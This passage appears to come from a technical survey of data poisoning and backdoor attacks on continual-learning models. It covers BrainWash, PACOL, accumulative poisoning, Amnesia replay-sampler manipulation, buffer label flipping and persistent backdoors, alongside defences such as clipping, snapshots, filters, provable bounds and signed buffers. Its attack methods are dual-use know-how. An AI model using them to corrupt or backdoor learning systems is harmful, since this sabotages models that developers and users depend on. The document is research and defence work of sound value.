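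The attacker can work this out without the old example. If the attacker labels a stand-in input $\hat{x}$ with the old model's prediction, $3\hat{x}$, the loss on that input after the attack is $\frac{1}{2}\hat{x}^2(\tilde\theta - 3)^2$, so any nonzero $\hat{x}$ leads to the same choice of noise. K-priors also use the old model to label inputs, although BrainWash does not use a K-prior.

In a real network, stand-ins for the old data worked just as well as the data itself. On CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks, the attack made a learner that used Elastic Weight Consolidation forget 28.8 points with inverted images and 28.2 with the real old data. Without the attack, the learner forgot 5.2 points. Cruder inverted images still caused 23.6 points of forgetting.

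Solving the two-level problem exactly would require differentiating through the whole training run, as a metagradient does, so the attack considers only the next training step. If that step is small, this amounts to searching for new data whose gradient has a strongly negative inner product with the past gradient, which is the same conflict that GEM is designed to remove.

### How far accuracy fell

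Abbasi and colleagues tested five learners that penalise changes to parameters important for earlier tasks. The table gives backward transfer on CIFAR-100, in percentage points. Pixel values ran from 0 to 1, so a limit of 0.3 allows changes of up to 30% of the brightness range.

| Learner | No noise | Random, 0.1 | BrainWash, 0.1 | Random, 0.3 | BrainWash, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic Weight Consolidation | $-5.2$ | $-5.1$ | $-12.6$ | $-12.2$ | $-29.1$ |
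| AFEC | $-2.9$ | $-3.6$ | $-8.8$ | $-14.4$ | $-24.6$ |
| ANCL | $-0.1$ | $-0.2$ | $-4.4$ | $-3.6$ | $-30.4$ |
| Memory Aware Synapses | $-1.8$ | $-1.8$ | $-6.4$ | $-9.6$ | $-17.9$ |
| Riemannian Walk | $-6.0$ | $-5.1$ | $-14.5$ | $-25.5$ | $-21.6$ |

With the smaller limit, random noise had almost no effect, so the additional forgetting came from the attacker's choice of noise. With the larger limit, random noise alone caused much of the damage, and for Riemannian Walk it did more damage than the attack.

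This version of the attack does not account for the learner's accuracy on the new task. For the learner with Elastic Weight Consolidation, that accuracy fell from 68% to 26% at the larger limit, which a developer with clean test data would notice. A more cautious version also rewards accuracy on clean examples of the new task. With this version, accuracy on the new task was 42%, and backward transfer was still $-24.7$.

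Penalising parameter changes more strongly was a poor defence because it reduced the damage only slightly and made the learner much worse overall. MetaPoison, an older attack not designed for continual learning, produced a backward transfer of $-22.9$ in the same setting, so these learners are also vulnerable to more general poisoning methods.

### Attackers who have old data

*Data Poisoning Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes an attacker who has the model and the training data of every task. This access lets the attacker target a single old task. The attacker trains a second network to produce noise that raises the loss on that task while keeping the model's predictions on the other tasks close to what they were.

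With Elastic Weight Consolidation, the attack lowered accuracy on the first of five tasks from 90% to 60%. Each task scrambled the pixels of handwritten digits differently. Accuracy on the other four tasks, including the new one, stayed above 93%, so checking the new task would not reveal the attack. The attack was much less precise when the tasks consisted of different digits. Accuracy on the target task fell by only 5 points, and accuracy on some of the other tasks changed by more.

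PACOL, by Liu and Ditzler (2023), needs data from only the task it attacks. An obvious way to make a model forget a task is to train it on old examples with the wrong labels, but this requires inserting recognisable old data. PACOL instead adds noise to new examples, keeps their correct labels, and tries to make their gradient match that of the mislabelled old ones:

$$\nabla\ell(\theta; x_{\text{new}} + \delta, y_{\text{new}}) \approx \nabla\ell(\theta; x_{\text{old}}, y_{\text{wrong}}).$$

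PACOL erases old knowledge by matching gradients, a technique Tiwari and colleagues used to preserve it. Li and Ditzler had already proposed PACOL's objective in *Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks Against Continual Learning Neural Networks*, for an attacker with full access to the model. In PACOL's weaker versions, the attacker has neither the parameters nor the exact old data, and trains a substitute model on similar examples.

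Poisoning 5% of the data in the last two rotated-digit tasks lowered accuracy on the first task from 63% to 56% when the attacker had full access to the model, and to 60% when the attacker used a substitute model of a different design. Inserting mislabelled old images lowered it to 33%, but mislabelled images are easier to find. In a test on images of zeros and ones, the best filter caught 98% of them, while none of the four filters caught more than about 18% of PACOL's images.

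### Poisoning one task without the model

*Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025) gives the attacker much less access. The attacker supplies the data for one task and sees neither the model nor any other task, so the poison can't depend on either. The poison is ordinary image corruption, such as blur.

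| Attack | Access to the model | Data from earlier tasks | Intended damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | parameters | all tasks | one chosen task |
| PACOL, full access | parameters | the chosen task | one chosen task |
| PACOL, weaker versions | none | similar examples | one chosen task |
| BrainWash | parameters | none | all earlier tasks |
| Single-task poisoning | none | none | earlier and later tasks |

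In one test, the attacker blurred one of the two classes in the third of five CIFAR-10 tasks. The learner used Learning without Forgetting, which records the old model's predictions on the new task's images and penalises changes to them. Its final accuracy fell from 62% to 44% on earlier tasks and from 64% to 50% on later ones. When a network trained on the classes together, the same corruption did not reduce accuracy on the other classes.

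The attack probably works partly because this learner uses the new images as its memory, as a K-prior uses its stored inputs. Corrupting the images therefore also corrupts the learner's record of what the old model had learned. Pawlak and colleagues suggest that the attack also works because the network learns to tell blurred images from sharp ones instead of learning what the objects look like.

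The results for Elastic Weight Consolidation are less informative because its final accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 18% without an attack, so an attack could not lower it much. The attacker also has to corrupt nearly all the images in the affected classes, since corrupting 80% was much less effective than corrupting all of them.

The developer may not notice the problem, because the images set aside for validation come from the same poisoned source. Pawlak and colleagues propose saving a snapshot of the network before each task and measuring how much its internal activity changes during training. If it changes more than it did on an early task known to be clean, the developer restores the snapshot and skips the new task.

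At the best threshold tested, this method detected 85% of attacks that corrupted every class and 70% of those that corrupted half. It wrongly flagged about 2% of clean tasks, but the reported percentages are consistent with a test of about 45 clean tasks and 20 poisoned ones, so that 2% would be a single false alarm. The learner also learns nothing from tasks the defence rejects. *Adversary Aware Continual Learning* (2024) describes a defence against backdoors that tries to classify even the attacker's altered images correctly instead of detecting them.

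### Whether real examples protect a learner

Training on a stored example reduces how far poison moves the parameters. In the one-parameter model, the poisoned example $(0.7, 3)$ moved $\theta$ from 3 to 4.29. If the learner also trains on the stored example $(2, 6)$, $\theta$ ends at $14.1/4.49 = 3.14$, and the stored example's loss is 0.04 instead of 3.31.

The best evidence for this protection comes from Pawlak and colleagues, who repeated the blurring attack on a learner with a buffer of 2,000 images. Its final accuracy on earlier tasks was 73.9% without the attack and 73.8% with it, and accuracy on later tasks did not fall either. But the buffer did not protect the poisoned task itself. When the attacker blurred both of that task's classes, accuracy on its clean images fell from 75% to zero.

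Buffers were less effective against BrainWash, whose attacker has the model and can choose the noise to suit it. The 2024 version of the paper adds two replay learners with 1,000 stored images each. Backward transfer fell from $-18.9$ to $-23.1$ for ordinary experience replay and from $-9.8$ to $-16.6$ for a variant called ER-ACE. When the attacker could also read the buffer, it fell to $-27.7$ and $-17.0$. Abbasi and colleagues used the larger noise limit in these tests and report no comparison with random noise. In the tests without a buffer, random noise of that size added between 3.5 and 19.5 points of forgetting, so it might explain much of the damage here too.

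Imitations of old data protect less reliably. Liu and Ditzler attacked a learner that used a generator to produce its replay images, and accuracy on the first of five digit tasks fell from 87% to 66% with 5% poison. *Poisoning Generative Replay in Continual Learning to Promote Forgetting* describes an attack that adds patterns to training images and changes their labels. The generator fails to reproduce the patterns, so later replay can attach the wrong labels to images that look ordinary.

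In the blurring test, the attacker could alter only the poisoned task, so the 2,000 stored images were clean when that task arrived. Pawlak and colleagues call this guarantee unrealistic. An attacker who supplies several tasks can get poisoned images into the buffer, and one with write access to it can change the stored images directly.

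## Poisoning a data stream with a small store of past points

The BrainWash attacker has all the data for the next task before the learner trains on it. But when a learner updates on one example at a time, an attacker has to alter each example as it arrives, without knowing what comes next. The attacker can then best predict future examples from the past ones it has kept.

Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, studied an easier case, where the attacker knows the whole stream in advance and can change a limited number of examples anywhere in it. They attacked linear classifiers. With a constant or slowly shrinking step size, an attacker who cared only about the final model did best by changing the last examples. When the step size shrank quickly, the first examples mattered most, and the attacks did more damage. They suggest using an average of recent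 models to limit the influence of any small group of examples, but they did not test this.

### Poisoning as a control problem

Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, remove the attacker's knowledge of the future. Their attacker knows the learner's update rule, its starting parameters and every example so far, and may also have some points collected from the same source before the attack. At each step the attacker sees the clean example $z_t$ and replaces it with $a_t$, at a cost of

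$$w\,c(\theta_t) + d(z_t, a_t).$$

Here $c$ is low when the model is close to what the attacker wants, $d$ measures how much the attacker changed the example, and $w$ sets the balance between them. The attacker tries to minimise the expected total over all future steps, with later steps counting slightly less. This is a control problem because each change also determines the model the attacker works with next.

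Suppose a learner keeps a running average, $\theta \leftarrow 0.9\,\theta + 0.1\,a$, where $a$ is the example it receives, and every clean example is 0. The attacker can change $a$ and wants $\theta$ to be 1. Its loss at each step is $10(\theta - 1)^2 + a^2$, using the updated $\theta$. Without an attack, $\theta$ stays at 0 and the loss is 10 per step. An attacker who minimises each step's loss separately ends up with $\theta = 0.5$ and a loss of 2.75 per step. One who plans ahead ends up with $\theta = 0.91$ and a loss of 0.91 per step. The short-sighted attacker changes the examples too little because most of the benefit of each change comes in later steps.

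Planning is simple here because the clean examples are always 0. In a real stream, the attacker draws possible future examples from the stored points, works out the best sequence of changes to them, and makes only the first change. At the next step, the attacker has one more stored point and plans again. Engineers call this model predictive control. Zhang and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which uses the stored points to train an attack policy once, before the attack begins.

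### How much the stored points help

In a test on artificial data, the learner grouped numbers into two clusters centred on $-1$ and 1, while the attacker tried to move its estimates of the centres to $-3$ and 3. After 500 steps, the total score, where lower is better for the attacker, was 3,643 without an attack and 3,372 with a short-sighted attacker. An attacker that planned ahead using model predictive control reduced it to 1,265, almost as low as the 1,256 achieved by an attacker who knew every future example. The planning attacker made large changes early and needed only small ones afterwards.

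Zhang and colleagues then ran ten tests on real data, giving the planning attackers 1,000 stored points. Model predictive control matched the attacker who knew the future in all seven tests where it planned 80 steps ahead. In the other three, it planned only 20 steps ahead because computing time was limited, and the policy trained in advance did better. In these tests, computing time limited the attacker much more than not knowing the future did.

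But these tests may have been too easy. Each stream drew its clean examples at random from a fixed data set. One of these sets, Sonar, has only 208 records, so a store of 1,000 random draws would contain about 99% of them. The tests also left out drift, which is common in continual learning and can make old points a poor guide to future ones.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, with $n$ stored points, the gap between the attacker's cost and the best possible cost shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is also the rate at which the error of a random rehearsal buffer shrinks. But the bound is far too loose to explain the results. With the discounting used in the experiments and only 100 distinct examples in the data, the attacker would need to store about 1.4 million points before the bound ruled out even the worst possible outcome with 95% confidence.

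### Accumulative poisoning

A developer who monitors accuracy can stop training when accuracy starts to fall. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that leaves accuracy almost unchanged until a single step makes it collapse. The attack uses the inner product that GEM checks, but with held-out data in place of GEM's buffer. If $g_T$ is the gradient of the next batch and $g_{\text{val}}$ is the gradient on held-out data, a step on that batch does harm when $g_{\text{val}} \cdot g_T$ is negative.

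The attacker alters many batches so that the parameters reach a point where the product for a later batch, called the trigger, is strongly negative. The trigger itself can be clean. The held-out loss must stay within a set tolerance until the trigger arrives.

This can happen with a model that predicts $\theta x$. Let the held-out example be $(1, 3)$ and the trigger $(2, 5)$, with gradients $\theta - 3$ and $4\theta - 10$. At $\theta = 2.4$ these are $-0.6$ and $-0.4$, so their product is positive and training on the trigger lowers the held-out loss. At $\theta = 2.6$ they are $-0.4$ and $0.4$, so training on the same trigger raises it. Between these two values of $\theta$, the held-out loss falls from 0.18 to 0.08, so a monitor would report an improvement.

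The harm is small in this model, but if a model has more parameters, an attacker can also make it more sensitive to changes in them. A model that predicts $abx$ gives the same answers with $a = 60$ and $b = 0.1$ as with $a = 2$ and $b = 3$. Raising $b$ by 0.1 changes the prediction for $x = 1$ by 6 in the first case and by 0.2 in the second.

Pang and colleagues tested the attack on an image network that had trained on clean CIFAR-10 data for 40 epochs, or passes over the data. The accumulative phase lasted two more epochs, or 1,000 steps. The table gives accuracy before and after one step on the final batch.

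| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| One poisoned batch, clipped gradients | 83.38% | 72.07% |
| Accumulative phase and clean trigger, clipped gradients | 82.09% | 27.66% |
| One poisoned batch, no clipping | 83.38% | 10.18% |
| One batch of altered images | 83.38% | 80.52% |
| Accumulative phase and trigger, altered images | 81.16% | 70.13% |

The fall to 27.66% comes from a simulation of federated learning, in which the attacker altered gradients directly. The learner clipped gradients, shortening any with a length above 10. Without clipping, the attacker needs no accumulative phase, because one greatly enlarged gradient reduces the network to guessing. When the attacker could only alter images, by up to 10% of the brightness range, the accumulative attack lowered accuracy by 11 percentage points.

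The attacker also had a lot of access, since they could read the current parameters at every step and altered every batch in the accumulative phase. In the federated case, one client in a hundred could be enough to do this if the server clips only the sum of the updates, because that client can cancel out all the others. With images, altering 10% of each batch still caused a drop of 6 points. The attacker also needed a store of held-out data and had to know the trigger batch in advance, which in practice probably means supplying that batch themselves.

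Restoring the snapshot from just before the trigger recovers the model's accuracy but leaves it vulnerable to the same batch. A safe snapshot has to come from before the accumulative phase, and the developer may not be able to tell from the accuracy record when that phase began.

### Clipping and comparison with an old snapshot

Stricter clipping works against this attack, but it also slows ordinary learning. When Pang and colleagues reduced the maximum gradient length from 10 to 0.1, accuracy after the trigger was 81% instead of 28%, although a stronger version of the attack still lowered it to 77%. Four standard anomaly detectors were less useful, because they rated images from the accumulative phase as more normal than ordinary poisoned images.

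Pang and colleagues did not test the most direct defence, taking the inner product of each batch's gradient with the gradient on clean held-out data before each step. A-GEM already does this with its buffer. The check would probably flag the trigger, but it could miss the accumulative phase, since the attacker chooses those batches partly so that their gradients agree with clean ones.

Old snapshots can help identify poisoned examples, because an attacker designs poison for the current parameters and it often affects older ones differently. *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) compares the current model's prediction for each new image with an earlier model's. If the two predictions differ too much, the learner adjusts the image to counteract the suspected poison. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a network that started at 86.3%.

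| Defence | Clean data only | After accumulative phase | After trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 75.7% | 50.4% |
| Gradient clipping | 86.2% | 79.7% | 75.1% |
| Adjusting every image | 77.2% | 80.1% | 75.3% |
| Adjusting suspicious images | 84.7% | 81.2% | 77.3% |

Under attack, using the snapshot was only about two points better than clipping, and it was slightly worse on clean data. Its advantage over adjusting every image is much clearer, because it avoids spoiling clean ones. The accumulative phase in this test lasted only one to three batches, so we can't tell how well any of these defences would work over 1,000 steps.

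An attacker who knows about the comparison can design poison that passes it, but this weakens the attack. In one test on an undefended network, the drop at the trigger shrank from 30 points to 5 when the attacker tried to avoid detection. The snapshot also has to be old enough. For one type of network, poisoned images stood out clearly only when it was at least 28 epochs old.

### Filtering the stream

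A learner can also reject suspicious examples before training on them. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019) compared several such filters for linear classifiers in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*. The weakest filter rejected only unusually large inputs. They proved that an attacker can steer the model to any chosen target despite this filter, and that getting ten times closer to the target takes only a fixed number of extra examples.

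The most effective filter, Slab, measures how far a new example is from its own class's average along the line that joins the two class averages. If the negative average is at $-1$ on that line and the positive average is at 1, an example at $-1$ with a positive label is 2 units from its class's average. Slab ignores differences in other directions, so it can set a strict limit in the direction that separates the classes and still accept most ordinary examples. In the experiments, it could block the attacks while keeping 70% to 80% of the clean data. The averages have to come from clean examples, so the defender also needs a store of past points collected before the attack.

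*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, a 2025 survey, describes continually updated models as more resistant to traditional poisoning. This seems to depend on how much the model learns from each clean example. Wang and colleagues construct two cases in which the attacker adds one poisoned example for every ten clean ones and the learner's only defense is to limit the size of inputs. With a single feature, clean examples quickly undo the damage, and the learner misclassifies at most 10% of them. With 10,000 features, of which each example shows only one, the attacker can almost always make the learner misclassify at least half of the first million.

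Their tests on real data showed the same pattern. Poisoning did the least damage to a classifier of breast cancer records, which used nine features, and the most to a classifier of film reviews, which used 100. With weak filters, the film review classifier made more extra mistakes than there were poisoned examples.

### Provable limits on the damage

Filters that stop today's attacks may fail against better ones. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, calculate a limit that holds for any strategy, including one that adapts to every update. They assume that each example has a fixed probability of coming from the attacker, who must choose it from a limited set. For any function $V$ of the parameters, the attacker's long-run average of a harmful quantity $\ell$ can't exceed

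$$\max_{\theta,\,a}\;\Big(\ell(\theta) + \mathbb{E}[V(\theta')] - V(\theta)\Big),$$

where $\theta'$ is the next value of $\theta$ if the attacker's choice is $a$. The changes in $V$ cancel out over a long run, which leaves only the average of $\ell$. The difficulty is to find a $V$ that gives a useful limit.

In the running-average example, suppose 5% of examples come from the attacker and must lie between $-1$ and 1, while all the others are 0. Let $\ell = |\theta|$ be the estimate's distance from 0, and let $V = 10|\theta|$. After one update, the expected value of $V$ is at most $9|\theta| + 0.05$, so $\ell$ plus the expected change in $V$ is at most 0.05. Therefore, no strategy lets the attacker keep the estimate more than 0.05 from 0 on average.

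Bose and colleagues compute such limits for estimating averages and for linear classifiers, and use them to choose safer settings, such as the step size. None of the attacks they tried on image classifiers exceeded the limits. They also applied the method to a simple linear model that scores chatbot answers for helpfulness, because the people who rate answers could poison the ratings. Extending the method to deep networks remains an open problem.

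### Models that adapt while in use

Some models keep learning from the inputs that users send them, which is called test-time adaptation. This helps when those inputs differ from the training data, for example because of a new camera. The inputs have no labels, so the model typically learns by becoming more confident in its own predictions. If several users share the model, one user's inputs can affect the answers that others get. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025), which describes an attack on federated test-time adaptation, cites earlier findings that a few poisoned inputs can greatly reduce accuracy.

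Those findings may exaggerate the danger. Su, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* that one earlier attack needed the live parameters and other users' inputs, and another inserted all its poison before adaptation began. They gave their attacker only the original model and the answers to the attacker's own queries. The attacker used these answers to train a copy of the changing model, and used their own inputs in place of other users' inputs. Poison made with the copy worked about as well as poison made with the real parameters. Even so, adaptation methods were more robust than earlier work had suggested.

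Su and colleagues identify several features that help, including ignoring uncertain predictions. Two of the others use past parameters. The model can average its parameters over time, much as Wang and Chaudhuri recommended, or randomly reset some of them to their original values.

A more recent attack is harder to notice. Operators usually have no labels to measure accuracy with, but they can check whether the model suddenly predicts one class too often. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) describes an attack that tries to cause errors only on inputs with a chosen pattern, such as a sticker on an object, while keeping other predictions close to normal. The attacker has the model's original parameters and a set of their own images, and uses some of them in place of other users' inputs when designing the poison. The attack succeeded about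 90% of the time, but it works only if the attacker's inputs are in the same batch as the victim's.

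## Attacks on the buffer itself: Amnesia and label flipping

An attacker who poisons a stream usually has to keep supplying bad examples, because later clean ones undo some of the damage. The effects of tampering with the rehearsal buffer last longer, because the learner uses the buffer at every later update to estimate the past gradient.

The attacker may not need to change the buffer's contents. In the two-example model from the section on experience replay, $\theta$ settles at 2.6 if the learner replays both $(2, 6)$ and $(1, 1)$. If the sampler always picks $(1, 1)$, $\theta$ falls to 1 and the loss on $(2, 6)$ rises from 0.32 to 8, even though both stored examples are intact.

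Attacks on the order of ordinary training data came first. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) found that a single badly ordered pass through unchanged data could undo all of a model's learning. The effect can also be small. In *Let the Neurons Die* (2026), Li, Qiu and colleagues chose 100 of 60,000 handwritten digits to put at the start of training, and accuracy after five passes was 95.0% instead of 95.9%. They ran each version once, so part of that difference may be chance. An attacker who only reorders the data also has to let the learner see every example, whereas a replay sampler can leave some out for good.

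### The insider who chooses what to replay

*Amnesia* (Sharshar, Kumar and Guizani, 2026) studies an insider who controls only the program that selects stored examples for replay. The insider can read the stored labels and a log of each example's loss from its last replay, but can't change the examples or access the model or the new data. An auditor checks that each batch contains the usual number of replayed examples and that its mix of classes stays close to the buffer's.

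Let $p_{0,c}$ be the share of class $c$ in the buffer, $p_c$ its share of the replayed batch, and $u_c$ its average loss in the log. The insider chooses the batch's class mix by solving

$$\max_{p}\ \sum_c u_c\,p_c \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c |p_c - p_{0,c}| \le \delta.$$

The insider gives as much replay as possible to the classes with the highest loss, while changing no more than a share $\delta$ of the batch, measured by the total variation distance between the two mixes. The best solution moves slots from the classes with the lowest loss to the class with the highest until the change reaches $\delta$.

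In the main experiments, the buffer holds 500 examples, the learner replays 10% of them at each step, and $\delta$ is 0.1, so at most 5 of the 50 replay slots can change class. With ten equally common classes, each class normally gets 5 slots, so the insider could still drop one class from the batch entirely.

Sharshar and colleagues also test a limit on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which depends on the ratios between the new and old shares. The best solution under this limit shifts every class a little and never empties one. The same value of 0.1 allows more movement with this limit. For example, if ten classes start with 5 slots each, raising five of them to 7 and lowering the other five to 3 changes 10 slots, but the divergence is only 0.08.

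Once the class counts are fixed, the insider picks examples from each class, favouring those with the highest loss. The audit does not limit this choice.

An honest sampler could fail the audit, because fifty random draws from ten equal classes miss the exact proportions by about 8 slots on average, and the total variation limit allows only 5. Checking each batch makes sense only if the system normally fills a fixed quota for each class. Sharshar and colleagues also check the average class mix over ten batches, and random draws would usually pass that check.

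### How far accuracy fell

The table gives final accuracy in per cent under the KL limit, averaged over five runs. ER-ACE is a version of experience replay that limits how much new examples can disturb what the network has learned about old classes.

| Data set | Experience replay | Attacked | ER-ACE | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split CIFAR-10 | 50.4 | 29.3 | 65.2 | 34.2 |
| CORe50 | 55.4 | 32.5 | 68.7 | 36.0 |
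| Split CIFAR-100 | 35.2 | 20.3 | 44.2 | 23.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 17.0 | 8.2 | 23.5 | 13.1 |

The learners lost between 41% and 52% of their accuracy. Two other replay methods, including Dark Experience Replay++, had similar losses on most of the data sets. Attacks under the total variation limit did slightly more damage in most cases but were easier to detect. For example, they left experience replay with an accuracy of 25.1% on CIFAR-10.

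The insider doesn't need up-to-date information about the buffer. Even with class counts 500 steps old, the attack lowered ER-ACE's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 36.8%. It added 24 seconds to a training run of about eleven and a half minutes, so the delay would be hard to notice.

### Class mix or choice of examples

Sharshar and colleagues attribute the damage to the class mix, because extra replay for some classes means less for others. Their audit measurements make this hard to accept as the main cause. Moving one slot out of 50 to another class uses 20% of the total variation limit. On CIFAR-10, three of the four learners used no more than about 5% of that limit in 95% of batches, so the class counts in those batches must have been as close to normal as whole numbers allow.

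That leaves the choice of examples within each class, which can matter. *Replay can provably increase forgetting* (Mahdaviyeh, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) proves that replaying a few old examples can be worse than replaying none, even without an attacker. This can happen in a linear model with three parameters. Suppose the old task has the inputs $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 0)$, both with target 0, and training on it ended at the parameters $(0, 0, 1)$. The new task has one input, $(2, 1, 1)$, also with target 0. Gradient descent moves to the nearest parameters that fit all the examples in use.

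| Old inputs replayed | New parameters | Total squared error on the old task |
|---|---|---|
| None | $(-0.33, -0.17, 0.83)$ | 0.14 |
| $(1, 0, 0)$ | $(0, -0.5, 0.5)$ | 0.25 |
| $(0, 1, 0)$ | $(-0.4, 0, 0.8)$ | 0.16 |
| Both | $(0, 0, 0)$ | 0 |

Replaying either input alone increases forgetting. An insider who had to replay exactly one would choose $(1, 0, 0)$, the more harmful of the two, and checking class counts could not distinguish this choice from the other.

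But the Amnesia insider favours examples with high loss, which should usually help the learner, because it has forgotten those examples most. To find out which part of the attack causes the damage, Sharshar and colleagues switched off the preference for high loss and the step that enforces the limit, one at a time. These are the results for ER-ACE on CIFAR-10.

| Sampler | Accuracy | Backward transfer | Share of limit used in 95% of batches |
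|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65.2% | $-15.3$ | – |
| High-loss preference only | 68.6% | $-12.4$ | – |
| KL limit only | 45.1% | $-31.7$ | up to 52% |
| Total variation limit only | 47.4% | $-26.1$ | up to 118% |
| Preference and KL limit | 34.2% | $-56.9$ | up to 1% |
| Preference and total variation limit | 32.3% | $-60.3$ | up to 4% |

The preference on its own raised accuracy by 3 points, as we would expect from extra practice on hard examples. The limit on its own lowered accuracy by about 20 points, which is puzzling because without a preference the formula returns the buffer's normal mix, and Sharshar and colleagues state that the attack then has no effect. One version also exceeded the limit it was supposed to enforce. These samplers must have differed from the ordinary one in some other way.

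The combination is just as hard to explain. Adding a limit to a helpful preference should bring the class mix closer to normal and leave accuracy between 65% and 69%, but accuracy fell to about half that. In other tests, forgetting increased when the limit was looser, which suggests that the class mix matters. But it also increased with larger buffers, which Sharshar and colleagues attribute partly to the wider choice within each class.

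The large drops in accuracy are consistent across four data sets and four learners, which is good evidence that letting an attacker control the sampler is dangerous. But we can't yet say how much of the damage comes from changing the class counts and how much from choosing particular examples within each class. One test would keep the class counts exactly normal and change only which examples the sampler draws within each class. Another would change the counts and draw at random within classes.

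### Flipping every stored label

An attacker with write access to the buffer can do damage more directly. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (Ariffin, Haris and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained to sort internet connections into harmless traffic and seven kinds of attack. The network learned these eight classes two at a time, in four stages. Harmless traffic, which makes up 77% of the data, appeared only in the first stage. After each stage, the attacker gave every stored example a wrong label, chosen at random from the other classes in the buffer.

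The attack flipped every label in the buffer. Accuracy fell from 99.95% to 0.53% when the buffer held 1% of each class's training data, and to 0.52% when it held 5% or 10%.

A network with no buffer also ended at 0.52%, so by this measure a buffer full of wrong labels performed the same as no buffer. That figure is the share of the test data in the last stage's two classes (1,181 of 227,723 connections).

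The attacked network probably learned the newest classes and gave older traffic the wrong older labels, as the buffer had trained it to do. Ariffin and colleagues conclude instead that it could no longer learn even the newest classes and put almost everything into a single class, but their other measure, the F1 score, suggests otherwise. A class has a high F1 score if the network finds most of its members and raises few false alarms. With flipped labels, the average over the eight classes was 0.21, close to the 0.25 that a network would score if it identified the last two classes perfectly and got everything else wrong. Without a buffer, the average was 0.001.

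Random flipping would probably do much less harm if the attacker changed fewer labels. In the last stage, the buffer holds six older classes. If the attacker flips a share $r$ of each class's labels at random, each of the five wrong classes gets $r/5$ of them, so the correct label remains the most common until $r$ exceeds $5/6$. An attacker who always uses the same wrong class needs to change just over half to make that class the most common label. These figures assume the network learns the most common label for similar examples, but a large network can also memorise individual wrong labels.

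Ariffin and colleagues tested only complete flipping, on one data set and with one random seed. They also didn't test it in the more realistic setting where every stage includes harmless traffic. In that setting, new data would keep correcting the largest class, and even a network without a buffer reached 77% accuracy.

An operator would notice a fall to 0.5% immediately, but the same write access allows an attack that is harder to notice. Ariffin and colleagues also planted a backdoor by altering some stored examples so that the network would classify attacks with a certain pattern as harmless. Overall accuracy stayed between 97.8% and 99.9%. The backdoor's estimated success rate was 95% to 100% in six of nine measurements. The calculation counted errors that the newly altered examples had not caused, which pushed the other three estimates above 100%, the highest possible rate.

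### Poison that reaches the memory through training data

A learner that replays generated samples has no stored labels to flip, but an attacker can corrupt its generator by mislabelling training data. In the main digit test of *Poisoning Generative Replay in Continual Learning to Promote Forgetting*, the attacker mislabelled a quarter of each task's training images. Accuracy on the current task stayed near 100%, but accuracy on earlier tasks fell to around 25% as soon as the learner moved on. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on earlier tasks fell to zero. When the damage appears, the learner no longer has the original data, so it can't simply train a new generator.

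Mislabelling only 5% of the digits left accuracy on earlier tasks above 70%. But in a separate test, where the attacker prepared the poison on a different type of network from the learner's, the same proportion lowered accuracy from 90% to 35%. The amount of poison therefore does not reliably predict the damage. Discarding generated images that looked unusual helped a little, but accuracy on earlier digits still fell below 50%.

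Continual learning can also remove a backdoor that an attacker has planted. Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, found that ordinary backdoors in image networks often stopped working after the network had learned two or three more tasks. They then designed backdoors that survive. In one version, the attacker controls training on only one task, and the rest are clean. These backdoors succeeded about 90% of the time on average across all the tasks, and accuracy on clean images fell by about 5% or less.

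The backdoor attacks worked about as well against learners with replay as against learners that penalise parameter changes. This is probably because clean old examples don't contain the pattern that activates the backdoor. Even a perfect reconstruction of the past gradient on clean data would not correct the network's answers when the pattern is present. The replay learners in these tests were A-GEM and one with a generator, so the results don't cover plain experience replay. Two existing defences lowered the success rate by at most 2.2%, but Guo and colleagues had adapted the backdoor to evade both.

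### Protecting the buffer

Label flipping works because the learner doesn't check the data it reads from storage. When an example enters the buffer, the training system can sign it together with its label and any stored prediction, then check the signature at every replay. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, so an attacker who can write to the storage but doesn't have the key can't change a label unnoticed.

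Signatures on individual examples don't show whether someone has removed examples or put back old ones. To detect this, the system also has to sign a fingerprint of the whole buffer after each change. Signing can't correct a label that was already wrong, and Ariffin and colleagues point out that an attacker might break into the labelling system instead. They recommend rechecking stored labels and features from time to time.

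Amnesia would pass all these checks, because every example it replays is genuine. The remedy is to compute each batch with a fixed random number generator from a seed, the step number and the buffer's fingerprint, so that the sampler can't choose which examples to replay. An auditor can then recompute the batch and check that it exactly matches the one the learner used, without a tolerance like 0.1. The training system has to record the batches it receives, since an insider who controlled the record could report one batch and deliver another. If the learner is designed to replay high-loss examples more often, the auditor also needs a signed record of the losses.

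The insider must not control the seed either. With ten equal classes, about one random batch in 260 contains no examples of a given class, so an insider who could choose a new seed for every batch would usually find one within a few hundred tries. Sharshar and colleagues suggest randomness beacons (public sources of random numbers that no single user controls), cryptographic logs and verified selection of examples. They leave testing these defences to future work.

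A system that can't reproduce its sampling can at least count how often it replays each example. If an honest sampler draws 50 of 500 examples at random at each step, it replays each one about 10 times in 100 steps, and the chance that it never replays a particular example is about 1 in 38,000. An insider who kept choosing the same few examples from each class would soon be detected, even if the class counts were perfect. But counting would not detect an insider who replayed every example equally often and chose harmful moments to do so.

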